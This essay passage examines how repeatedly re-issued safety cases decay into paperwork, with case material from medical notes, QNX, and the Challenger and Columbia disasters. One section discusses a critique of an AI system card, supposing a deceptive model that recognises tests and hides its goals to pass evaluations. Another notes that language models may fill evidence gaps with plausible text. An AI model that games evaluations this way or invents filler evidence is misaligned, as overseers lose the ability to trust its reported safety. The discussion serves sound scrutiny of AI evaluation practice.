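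The study did not measure whether copying led to worse care. Steinkamp and colleagues argue that copying wastes readers' time and spreads errors until nobody can correct every copy, but they see it as a rational response to a system that requires a complete new document at every visit, even when much of the information has not changed. They warn against banning it because that would scatter information across many short notes. A phone note contains about 42 new words on average, so a doctor would have to open ten or more to gather 500.

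Writers of safety cases face the same choice. If version 3 repeats everything from version 1, readers struggle to find what is new. If it refers back to earlier versions, they have to assemble the argument themselves. Steinkamp and colleagues would prefer a single document that staff edit over time, with a history of every change. In a safety case, readers could see from that history that neither the sentence about networks nor the test behind it had changed since version 1.

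### When a language model writes the draft

Writers copy partly because fresh text takes time to write, and language models remove much of that work. A model can turn the last safety case and a folder of new test results into a complete draft within minutes. This could be an improvement if the team spent the saved time repeating old tests, but it could also make the problem harder to see.

Copied text leaves traces, such as identical sentences and out-of-place references to walruses. A language model can reword an old claim so that it reads as though someone had just thought about it, even though the evidence is a year old. The method that Steinkamp and colleagues used would count most of the reworded text as new, and reviewers who take new wording as a sign of new work would make the same mistake.

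Language models could also make missing evidence harder to spot, which would weaken one of the main benefits of patterns. When a human writer has no evidence for a claim, it is often easiest to leave the space blank, where a reviewer can see it. A model instructed to complete the document may fill the space with something general and plausible. Earlier tools also filled in patterns automatically, but they used tables of data that engineers had prepared, so missing data was more likely to show up as a gap.

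People also notice problems while writing. In the method Hawkins proposes, the writer pauses after adding each layer of claims to look for defeaters, or reasons the claims might be false. A defeater found at that stage can still change the design. A team that starts with a finished draft that already has a favourable conclusion must look for doubts about an argument that reads well.

One way to detect paperwork in machine-written safety cases is to have a model draft one from each of two sets of test results, identical except that the system fails one important test in the second set. If both drafts conclude that the system is safe, they are paperwork in the sense used here, however closely they resemble expert work. Comparing the drafts with an expert's safety case would not detect this, because a copy of the expert's previous safety case would score well. Running the same experiment on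 human writers and comparing the results would show whether language models make the problem worse or only speed it up.

### What a template can show

The case for templates is that they make omissions visible and documents easy to compare. *A Structured Approach* argues that AI developers especially need templates because they lack a shared vocabulary. Two teams may mean quite different things by "robustness claim". A common template would let a regulator compare two companies' claims side by side, much as the House committee did with the spill plans.

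The paper also proposes software to support the templates. One tool would update the safety case automatically after each round of design or testing, another would let government bodies or accredited outsiders check it, and a registry would store the approved versions so that overseers could trace changes. The registry would help with the network example, since anyone could look up when the evidence for a claim last changed. The automatic updates might not help, because they would add new results only where engineers had run new tests. The claim about networks would stay unchanged in a newly dated document, and a checker looking for missing parts would find none.

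People who design patterns want them to reveal weak evidence. In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011) tried out a set of patterns on two real projects and made this one of their criteria. But they worked at the university that had developed the patterns, and two case studies are limited evidence of how a rushed team would use them.

A template can also grow so long that readers miss things in it. Writers tend to add material "just in case", which Hawkins thinks is one reason safety cases lose their focus on risk. When a document is re-issued repeatedly, each writer has more reason to add text than to delete it. Hawkins would limit the main argument to material that bears directly on how a hazard could arise or how the makers prevent it, and would put reasons for trusting the evidence in a separate argument. This rule gives later writers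 grounds for deleting text that earlier writers added.

The list of questions, the structure of the argument, definitions and descriptions of company procedures are the safest parts of a safety case to reuse, because they do not depend on the version of the system. Copying them gives the team more time for testing, and keeping them constant makes real changes easier to spot. Test results and judgements based on them are risky to reuse because they were true of a particular system under particular conditions, and copied text usually omits those conditions.

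A template can carry those conditions if it has spaces for them. In the network example, the claim could have had boxes next to it for the version tested, the date of the test and the reason the result still applies. A writer in a hurry could still copy what was in the boxes, but the safety case for version 3 would then have had "version 1" beside its claim about networks, and a reader could have caught the problem without opening another document.

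## Conclusions fixed before the argument is written

A writer can honestly fill in every box of a template with recent results for the right version and still produce paperwork. If the team ran only the tests it expected the system to pass, an unsafe system might have produced the same results. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases encourage teams to choose tests this way.

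### Leveson's objection

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses "safety case" to mean an argument for why a system is safe. People whose job is to make that argument are prone to confirmation bias, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and pass over whatever does not fit. Hazard analysis starts instead with how the system could hurt someone and works back to the causes. An engineer who has to show that an insulin pump is safe might collect reports of accurate dosing, while one who has to work out how it could kill a patient is more likely to think of a blocked tube or an allergic reaction.

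She proposes that the writers of a safety case try instead to show that the system is unsafe. The designers already have reasons to trust their design, and safety staff contribute most when they doubt it.

Hawkins lists this complaint beside another, after-the-fact assurance, which means trying to justify a system once it is finished. The two problems make each other worse. A team that finds a fault in a finished product has bad news to deliver and little time to act on it, whereas earlier it could have changed the design.

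Leveson also thinks the bias spreads to the regulator. According to Andrew Rae's summary of her view in a 2014 System Safety mailing list thread titled *NYTimes*, she suggested that a regulator who is given an argument for safety starts to think like the presenters and stops acting as their adversary. If so, independent review will only partly correct a one-sided case.

### A regulator's answer

Peter Wilkinson, who worked on Britain's offshore safety case regime in the 1990s and later led the development of Australia's offshore safety regulator, reviews Leveson's paper in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He accepts that her points about confirmation bias are important, but replies that they are why the British and Australian regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator, and he criticises her for neglecting the regulator's role. His answer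 works only where a capable outsider reads the safety case and can refuse permission, and he thought that American regulators had tended to have lower status and pay.

Wilkinson was harsher about her claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. She gave no source, and he said that North Sea data did not support it. But the figures he cited began in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime did, so they cannot show what changed when it started.

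Wilkinson also quoted a 2003 literature review by Vectra Group, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. In some companies, no one had examined the operation in a structured way before the safety case. That benefit comes mainly from a first safety case, and a team writing its tenth version may get much less of it.

### The dispute over the word "bias"

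In February 2014, members of the System Safety mailing list argued over whether "confirmation bias" was the right term for Leveson to have used. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, wanted to keep it for something narrower. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), he defined it as a loop in which people believe something, act on it, experience the world as if it were true and end up believing it more for that reason alone. He thought that someone who accepts a safety case because it is long and because honest people worked hard on it shows a different bias, which deserves its own name.

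Leveson (2014) replied in the same thread that psychologists do not define the term his way, and asked for references. Besnard (2014) traced the idea to an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. People tend to pick cards that could confirm the rule and neglect those that could refute it, though researchers disagree about why.

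Leveson was right about usage, since psychologists apply the term "confirmation bias" to how people search for, interpret and remember evidence. But *Confirmation Bias*, a chapter in a book on how people use evidence, argues that this broad label covers several strategies, some of them reasonable. For example, an engineer who distrusts a surprising test result may be right to suspect the equipment. So showing that a safety team favoured its existing view would not prove that it reasoned badly.

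Ladkin also had an objection that does not depend on definitions. Assessors in civil aviation, which does not formally require safety cases, read much the same arguments and evidence as assessors in industries that do, and he knew companies that had submitted the same material to both. He therefore expected any psychological effect to appear equally in both groups, and he saw no sign of a systematic difference. In the other thread, Ladkin (2014) added that civil aviation manages well by appointing a respected company colleague to look for mistakes in the design. Tom Ferrell, another list member, agreed that these reviewers show relatively little confirmation bias.

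This comparison concerns assessors, while Leveson worries mainly about writers. Aviation also differs from other industries in so many ways that its safety record cannot show how much the framing of arguments matters.

The best counterexample comes from Tracy White (2014), who set out to argue that an emergency door release on a passenger train was acceptably safe. White expected the device to improve safety because an official inquiry into the Waterfall rail accident had recommended it. The evidence showed that it increased the risk, and that removing or disabling it would make the train safer overall. White accepted that the author of a safety case can ignore bad results, but said a dishonest engineer can do the same under rules that prescribe specific tests. The example shows that a writer's expected conclusion can change, but not how often it does.

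White also criticised the alternative that Leveson prefers, the American military standard MIL-STD-882, because it produces evidence without explaining how that evidence shows that the system is safe. Piper Alpha had lifeboats, fire-resistant living quarters and emergency shut-off equipment.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) called some objections to safety cases easy to reject because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only produce a safety case at the end of development. But they considered confirmation bias a credible objection. All three worked at the University of York, where much of the theory of safety cases originated, so this was a concession from supporters.

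Habli and his colleagues add that industrial practice rarely matches the tidy accounts in research papers. So the complaint about late safety cases could still apply to a team with three weeks before a launch, even if it doesn't apply to the recommended method.

### What people have measured

The evidence on confirmation bias in safety arguments is thin. No published experiment seems to have measured how many flaws writers or assessors miss, or whether they miss fewer when asked a different question. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Chris Hobbs, a software engineer at BlackBerry QNX, reported a narrower experiment on whether the notation used for an argument influences its structure. He later described the result as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation, the type of diagram that worried Haddon-Cave, leads to confirmation bias. A NASA report (2016) found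 that researchers had also rarely run controlled experiments on methods for measuring confidence in safety arguments.

The interview evidence is mixed. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed. Some worried that safety cases are so flexible that a manufacturer can overlook or omit a hazard. But when participants rated seven challenges, excessive flexibility ranked sixth. Navigating large cases ranked first and managing change second.

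Three of the nine, including both software developers, thought writing a safety case made teams think more rigorously. One described noticing an assumption and asking whether there was any evidence for it. Leveson would predict the opposite, but the researchers recruited the nine through their own contacts and safety conferences, so they may have been unusually careful writers.

The most useful evidence comes from Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*. Between 2010 and 2016, QNX prepared six safety cases for its operating system for cars, trains and medical devices, and all six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 case, the team instead asked engineers to record every doubt they had about the system's safety, then tried to eliminate each one. A doubt could be that a claim was wrong, that the evidence was wrong, or that the evidence did not support the claim.

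The team found more than 20 problems it had previously missed. Some were trivial, but others would take time to fix and led to 13 requests for the certification body to accept a plan for fixing them later. One problem concerned an automatic check on new code. Programmers had to publish the results whenever they submitted a change, and in earlier years they had said that they did. When the team asked whether they could think of a time when they had not, some said the results were not always published again after a reviewer sent the code back for revision. These programmers had worried about this for some time but had never had an occasion to mention it.

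This is a company's account of one product, with no comparison group. A new method attracts attention, and another careful review might have found many of the same problems. Hobbs says ordinary audits could have found the problems he describes, although they did not. Some faults may also have been recent, in which case the earlier safety cases had not missed them. The account is still unusually relevant to re-issue, because the company approved a safety case for this product six times before anyone asked the question that brought out these doubts.

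The change also reduced the team's work, because QNX no longer had to prepare two versions of each argument, one for auditors and one to convince its own engineers. A team short of time could therefore ask the harder question, at least if it has engineers who will answer candidly.

Hobbs demonstrates the underlying problem with a game he describes in *421*, an interview on the Embedded podcast. He shows people the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and asks them to discover the rule behind the sequence by suggesting further numbers. They try 12, 14 and 16, which all fit, and announce that the rule is even numbers. The actual rule is only that each number must be larger than the last, which people find out when somebody tries 137. Tests that a team expects its system to pass are like 12, 14 and 16, because the system is about as likely to pass them whether or not it is safe.

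### When the release date comes first

A release date can fix the conclusion of a safety case even if nobody orders the writers to reach it. Suppose a company announces on 1 September that a new model will be available on 1 October. By the time the safety team starts writing, the sales staff have promised the model to customers and engineers have reserved computers to run it. An unfavourable safety case would mean breaking those promises. The writers know this when they decide which tests to run first, how to read an unclear result and when to stop testing.

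The decision to stop testing can do more damage than it seems. Suppose a safe system passes a certain test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. A pass on the first run is then 4.75 times likelier from a safe system. A team with a fixed date might accept a first pass but repeat the test after a failure, because failures are sometimes due to faulty equipment. If it allows itself three attempts and reports only the pass, an unsafe system gets through about 49% of the time, and a reported pass is only about twice as likely from a safe system. The full record could point the other way. Two failures followed by a pass are about 54 times likelier from an unsafe system than from a safe one. (These figures are invented, and assume that each run is independent.)

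Accounts of real deadlines fit this pattern. *Safety Investigations are Prone to Bias*, in The Chemical Engineer, describes strong pressure to launch the space shuttle Challenger on the agreed day before its last flight. The decision-makers believed the evidence that the shuttle was safe and ignored the argument that its seals might fail. Hobbs told Embedded that a large American aircraft manufacturer had put countdown clocks in conference rooms to remind engineers when their software was due. Companies he has worked for tie engineers' bonuses to on-time delivery only when the product is not safety-critical. But these are anecdotes, and people tend to remember the deadlines that ended badly.

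A vague standard makes the pressure harder to resist. Ladkin doubted Leveson's claim but described something similar in the rules for reusing software that had worked well in an earlier product. The rules require "adequate" documentation without defining the term, and assessors come under pressure to accept less than they should. A safety team that must decide a week before launch whether a model is "acceptably" safe is in much the same position.

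Hobbs therefore has his teams agree on the argument before they look for evidence. They ask everyone with a stake in the outcome whether the proposed evidence would convince them if the team obtained it. This settles what evidence would be enough but leaves open whether the system will meet that standard, so it differs from the practice Leveson criticises, despite the resemblance. It works only if the team keeps to the standard when the results are bad.

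Leveson's remedy, looking for ways the system could be unsafe, has a weakness under a fixed deadline. It can easily become a rule that the system is released unless someone proves it unsafe, and the people looking may have only a few days. Asking how the system could be unsafe helps them find hazards, but the developer must still show that the system is safe enough.

### How re-issue supplies the answer

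Writing a first safety case requires working out what to argue. For the next version, the writers start with an approved document that already contains the conclusion, the tests that supported it and the scores that reviewers accepted. They have to explain their conclusion only if it changes. A newly discovered problem may also exist in the version already on sale, and reporting it then means admitting that the last approval was wrong. QNX had to make such an admission to its certification body.

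Misreading unclear results can also inflate confidence over several versions. Suppose the writers are 90% confident that a model is safe, and a test gives a result that is equally likely whether or not it is. They should stay at 90%. If they read the result as mildly reassuring because they already trust the model, say as twice as likely from a safe model, their confidence rises to about 95%. If they do the same for the next two versions, it reaches nearly 99%, although none of the three results was evidence either way.

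The previous safety case can also help, because a worse score stands out if the team repeats the same tests under the same conditions. This only helps if someone is willing to treat the worse score as a reason to delay.

### A question about the Claude 4 system card

In 2025, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied much the same test to the system card that Anthropic published when it released its Claude 4 models. A system card reports how a developer tested a model and why it decided to release it. Nostalgebraist asked readers to imagine a company that released a deceptive model while wrongly believing it had checked enough, and suggested that this company's system card would look much like Anthropic's.

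The argument was that Anthropic had run the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training, used the results to guide training, and presumably stopped when enough of the tests came out well. Any model released this way would pass most of the tests. An unsafe model could also pass if it knew it was being tested and behaved accordingly, or if it had learned to behave well only in situations like those tested. Selecting the snapshot that passes has much the same effect as repeating a failed test until it succeeds.

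Some writers of the card's alignment assessment, which covers whether the model has harmful goals, replied that they had not meant it to be a safety case. They also said they had not trained the model against a fixed set of tests, because the testers kept changing their methods, though one writer conceded that this only moved the problem up a level. One argued that the model was not faking good behaviour, since it could not do so undetected. Another pointed out that they had also tested earlier models and early snapshots, and that a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some point.

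Nostalgebraist's question is strongest for a model that can recognise a test and hide its intentions, because behavioural tests would have looked much the same. The assessment's writers broadly agreed that their methods would not be enough for future models with that ability. The question is weaker for a model whose faults are visible. The card reported unflattering behaviour and advised users to be careful with instructions such as "take initiative", so its contents depended on how the model behaved.

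It is harder to tell whether the launch decision depended on the assessment. One of the assessment's writers said the team kept working until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to justify delaying the launch. This may be a sensible rule, but it makes the drawbacks of delay part of the safety judgement, so the team would accept worse problems if the launch date were firmer. Outsiders cannot tell how serious a problem would have had to be to delay the launch, because they saw only the model that Anthropic released.

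The evidence from earlier models and snapshots is the best reply to nostalgebraist, and it becomes more useful as a developer builds more models to compare. But much of what persuaded the team did not fit into the card. Nostalgebraist wanted developers to explain, for each experiment, what result they would have expected from a misaligned model, even if they found the answer reassuring. This would give readers the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that an unsafe system would produce the same favourable result.

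## Past approvals treated as proof of safety

When a team has approved several versions of a system and none has done any harm, that record starts to look like evidence of safety. The people who assessed the Nimrod saw its thirty years of flying this way. The Space Shuttle is a closer parallel to frequent re-issue, because NASA certified it again before every launch while trying to launch more often. The first 24 flights returned safely. On 28 January 1986 the 25th, Challenger, broke apart shortly after lift-off because hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket, and all seven people on board died.

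### How NASA certified a flight

NASA did not call its flight readiness review a safety case, but it worked much like one. The people responsible for each part claimed that it was ready and gave their reasons, and others decided whether to accept the claim. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, describes four levels of approval:

1. **Level IV:** contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly.
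2. **Level III:** NASA's project managers at its Johnson and Marshall centres reviewed those certificates, and the Kennedy launch site checked its own equipment.
3. **Level II:** the manager of the whole Shuttle programme received a certificate for every element.
4. **Level I:** about two weeks before launch, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters chaired a final conference.

Another meeting, a day before launch, dealt with unfinished work and new problems. Part of the reviewers' job was to examine anomalies from earlier flights and decide whether the explanations were convincing.

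Challenger's Level I review took place on 15 January 1986. The Commission found that NASA had followed the procedure, at least formally. The paperwork was several inches thick but did not mention the booster seals.

### More flights, same staff

NASA originally planned up to 60 Shuttle flights a year, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. By 1985 its goal was 24 a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986. The Presidential Commission concluded that nine had already strained the system and that NASA would probably not have managed 15. Meanwhile, retirements, hiring freezes and transfers were reducing the skilled workforce. Many contract employees at Kennedy worked at least 72 hours a week, and fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen minutes before a planned lift-off on 6 January 1986.

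Shuttles also began launching before engineers had examined the booster seals from earlier flights, which they could do only after recovering the boosters and taking them apart. The most serious seal failure before Challenger happened on a flight launched on 29 April 1985. Engineers discovered it on 25 June, eight days after the next Shuttle had taken off. Challenger's Level I review took place while the previous mission was still in orbit. That mission's booster seals were also damaged, but inspectors did not finish examining them until four days after the review.

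### How damage became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each "field joint" between segments. The second ring was a backup, and putty was supposed to protect both from hot gas. Another pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission traced what happened when it did:

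| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Reviewers accepted that some erosion might happen again |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed the main ring in two field joints, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | Reviewers accepted the risk |
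| April 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and its backup had eroded | The booster manager imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

The 1984 decision relied on a calculation and a laboratory test. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and the test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal, a margin of about 5%. The ring that failed in April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, explained that the 0.090-inch limit applied only if the main ring sealed.

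NASA blamed a pre-launch leak check that used too little air pressure, and raised the pressure. But the higher-pressure air blew holes in the putty, which let gas reach the rings. The share of flights with nozzle-ring problems was 12% before the first increase in pressure and 88% after the last. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect and accepted it to get a reliable leak check.

The account of the problem also shrank as it moved up the levels. After the January 1985 flight, an 18-page analysis named low temperature as a factor. At Level I, the analysis became a single chart that called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy", although NASA had officially stopped counting on the backup ring in December 1982. The chart cited a review from the year before and did not mention temperature. It had the same fault as the invented safety case for version 3, whose writer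 cited the version 2 document and never looked at the test.

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell of Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem, although his colleagues were still trying to solve it. When the Commission asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986 staff entered the problem as closed in the tracking system, so the system did not prompt Challenger's reviewers to discuss it.

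By then the review had lost most of its ability to detect a bad joint, because reviewers treated both undamaged and damaged rings as reasons to launch again. A damaged ring extended the range of damage that the Shuttle had survived, so only an accident could have counted against the joint.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted temperatures well below freezing. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below that temperature. Marshall's managers objected, and one said he was "appalled". Thiokol's managers conferred for about half an hour, overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

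Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later told the Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to show it was ready. Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest against the launch, could not quantify the danger because he had no data from such low temperatures. The lack of data should have been a reason not to launch, but the managers treated it as a weakness in his argument.

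The flight record did contain a warning, but the managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. When the undamaged flights are included, field joints showed heat damage on all four flights with ring temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the Commission chose the cutoff between warm and cold after seeing the results.

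### Standards that moved

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, wrote a separate appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it, he criticised officials for claiming a "safety factor of three" because gas had eaten only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed. If a bridge is designed to carry a load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the design has failed and has no safety factor, even if the bridge is still standing.

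Feynman found the same thing in the Shuttle's main engines as in its boosters. As far as he could tell, the original rule was that an engine could fly for a given time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts. When turbine blades in a fuel pump cracked, it limited their use to 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which the earliest cracks had appeared. That removed the factor of two. Defenders pointed out that one set of blades had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, but two other sets that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. In the end NASA counted only a complete fracture as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

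Feynman conceded that the last change might be reasonable if cracks always grew slowly enough to find between flights. Early standards are often too strict, and loosening them after learning more is legitimate. But he objected that NASA had loosened this one without understanding the cracks. He thought NASA had done so because engineers could not meet the original standards fast enough to keep to the launch schedule, and so "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time".

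A release date set in advance can influence which tests a team chooses, but here the standard for passing changed too. This is hard to see in any single document, since each correctly reports that the system met the current standard. A reader would have to compare the standards across many flights, as Feynman did. He gave less evidence of why the standards changed. He noted that Challenger was due to fly with an engine close to the new limit, which gave NASA a reason to keep the limit high, but he did not show that the schedule caused each change.

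### Following the rules

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the launch decision, called this process the normalisation of deviance. Haddon-Cave later applied the phrase to the Nimrod's fuel leaks. Engineers find something they had not predicted from the design, analyse it and judge it acceptable. They then compare the next finding with what they accepted before, so each step looks small. Vaughan argued that people at NASA did this by following the rules. In her account, ambitious goals and scarce resources had turned the technical culture of the Moon landings into a "culture of production", in which keeping to the schedule was part of doing the job properly.

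The launch constraint supports her. Under Marshall's definition, managers could treat a constraint as resolved if they had "sufficient rationale" to think the problem would not recur. Mulloy said his waivers followed this procedure, because he had compared each new observation with past experience and concluded that it was safe to fly. But staff did break NASA's rules by not reporting the constraint to Level II. The managers of Levels I and II therefore approved Challenger's launch without knowing about the constraint or the six previous waivers.

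Vaughan's account still seems right about most of the history. The process-only audits that Haddon-Cave criticised would have found little wrong with Challenger's certificates. With better compliance, senior managers would have learned about the constraint, but the 0.090-inch calculation would still have been wrong.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, the Shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of the official report, applies Vaughan's phrase to both accidents. Foam may have come off on every mission. On 10% of the missions with visible evidence, it came off the part of the tank that shed the fatal piece. In another chapter, the Board noted that designers originally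 considered foam loss dangerous and were extremely worried about damage to the Shuttle's heat protection.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed, as one cause of the accident, reliance on past success instead of testing to find out why systems were not meeting their requirements. According to Space.com's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, the Board found that pressure to maintain the flight schedule led managers to accept substandard performance because it had not interfered with earlier flights.

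NASA had also accumulated many old waivers. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, also from Space.com, cites a count by the newspaper Florida Today of 1,672 waivers for accepted flaws in critical systems, twice as many as when Challenger was lost. The number alone proves little, since a programme can collect harmless exceptions as it ages, but NASA later cancelled many of the waivers, and a senior Shuttle manager described these as "clutter and out-of-date paperwork". Among so many, managers could easily miss one whose original justification no longer held.

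NASA had given up its goal of 24 flights a year long before this. The GAO reported that after Challenger NASA planned for a maximum of 16, and the National Academies thought that three Shuttles could sustain only 8 to 10. Managers still grew used to foam loss on the slower schedule.

### What a run of successes can prove

Before Challenger, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The record of 24 successful flights could not settle the disagreement. The chance of 24 flights without a loss was 79% if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, so the record was only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right.

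The same data can give an upper limit. Suppose that every flight has the same chance *p* of loss, independently of the others. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which 24 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{24} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.117$$

From this record, NASA could rule out with 95% confidence only a risk above about 11.7% per flight, or one loss in eight or nine flights. To lower that limit to the managers' figure, it would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take 12,500 years at 24 flights a year.

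Even 11.7% is too generous, because the formula assumes that NASA flew the same system 24 times. In fact it changed the putty, introduced a lighter booster casing and raised the leak-check pressure. The limit depends on which flights resemble the next one:

| Flights counted | Number | 95% upper bound on chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| All flights before Challenger's last | 24 | 11.7% |
| Flights with the highest leak-check pressure in the field joints | 15 | 18.1% |
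| Flights since NASA settled on that pressure for the nozzle joints too | 7 | 34.8% |
| Flights with O-rings as cold as Challenger's, 31°F | 0 | No limit |

Most of the Shuttle stayed the same after the latest change, so earlier flights still provide some evidence about it, and excluding them all is too strict. But counting all 24 flights equally assumes that the changes did not matter, and that assumption needs an argument. An AI developer that cites its record of past releases has to make the same argument about a new model.

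These are upper limits, not best estimates. Ground tests, an understanding of the design, and experience with similar machines can justify much more confidence than a short run of flights. NASA's range safety officer, for example, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful work might bring this below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Counting only losses also ignores near failures such as the damaged rings, which were the most useful information in the flight record.

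### How much the schedule explains

The booster joint was faulty before the shuttle first flew in 1981, so the flight rate did not create the fault. In a 1977 test, the joint bent open when it should have closed, and Marshall engineers objected to the design in writing in 1978 and 1979. Managers also started accepting damage when flights were still rare. After the first O-ring erosion, in November 1981, they had four months before the next launch and did not raise it at the top-level review.

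A faster schedule later made it harder to correct the mistake. Engineers had less time to examine one flight before approving the next, and the same people had more flights to prepare. A lack of money made this worse. In one budget, NASA cut $83.3 million from the $285.3 million that the programme needed for Shuttle spare parts and supplies, and technicians had to take parts from other Shuttles to get Challenger ready. In its recommendations, reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the Commission wrote of "relentless pressure" to fly more often and told NASA to set a rate that matched its resources. By that reasoning, nine flights a year might have been safe with more staff and spares, and five might be too many for a smaller programme. The Columbia board likewise held the White House and Congress partly responsible for NASA's constraints.

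The Shuttle's software engineers also had to approve new versions repeatedly, because new payloads required changes, but they kept their standards. They checked each new line of code, then larger sections, then the whole system. A separate team then tested the software as a sceptical customer would. Engineers treated any error found at that stage as serious and studied how it had arisen to avoid repeating it. Feynman found no sign that this group had gradually fooled itself as the booster and engine teams had. The software team had the advantage that it could make a program fail on the ground without harming anyone, while the boosters flew in conditions that ground tests did not reproduce. Even so, managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests as unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

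## Reviewers who read too many similar documents

A growing number of safety cases can weaken review in three ways, even when reviewers give past approvals no weight. Reviewers may have too little time to read each document properly. They may pay less attention to passages they have read many times (habituation). They may also miss a serious flaw because such flaws are so rare that they no longer expect to find one.

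Reviewer fatigue can mean a shortage of time, habituation, or no longer expecting flaws, and each would cause reviewers to miss different flaws. A rushed reviewer would miss flaws throughout a document, especially in the parts that take longest to check. A habituated reviewer would miss them mainly in passages that had not changed. A reviewer who no longer expected flaws would miss them in new passages too, even with plenty of time. Hiring another reviewer helps only with the shortage of time.

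### How a review queue builds up

Suppose one team reviews a developer's safety cases one at a time, and each takes four weeks of work. If a new document arrives every eight weeks, the team is busy half the time. If one arrives every five weeks, it still has a fifth of its time free, so it might seem that each review would still take four weeks. But releases bunch together and some reviews run long, so a document often arrives while the team is working on an earlier one. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time from a document's arrival to the end of its review:

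$$T = \frac{S}{1 - S/I}$$

Here *S* is the average work per document and *I* is the average interval between documents, so *S/I* is the share of time the team is busy. With a release every eight weeks, *T* is 4 / (1 − 0.5), or 8 weeks. With one every five weeks, it is 4 / (1 − 0.8), or 20 weeks. The last column below shows the most work the team could put into each document while keeping *T* at eight weeks.

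| Average interval between releases | Average time to finish a review needing 4 weeks' work | Work per document that keeps the average at 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 3.4 weeks |
| 5 weeks | 20 weeks | 3.1 weeks |
| 4 weeks | No limit | 2.7 weeks |
| 3 weeks | No limit | 2.2 weeks |

At a re-issue interval of four weeks or less, documents arrive at least as fast as the team can review them, so the backlog never stabilizes. If the developer will not hire more reviewers or delay releases, the team has to read less of each document.

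The formula assumes that releases arrive at random, that review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), that the team reviews documents in order of arrival and never abandons a review, and that the pace has lasted long enough for the averages to settle. Companies plan their releases, so the first assumption is too pessimistic. If documents arrived exactly every five weeks but review times still varied as widely, the average would be about 11 weeks instead of 20. If every review also took exactly four weeks, no document would wait.

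The formula is also too optimistic because it assumes the team has no other duties, and safety staff usually do. No company would let a safety case wait 20 weeks, since it might have replaced the model by then. It would shorten the review to fit the launch date. So the formula is mainly useful for showing that the pressure to read less starts well before reviewers run out of hours.

### What reviewers do with less time

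American patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. The patent office presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner has to find a reason to refuse it, and one who runs out of time may grant a patent that should have failed. Each promotion cuts the time an examiner has per application by 10 to 15%, and examiners at the top grade get about half as long as those at the bottom.

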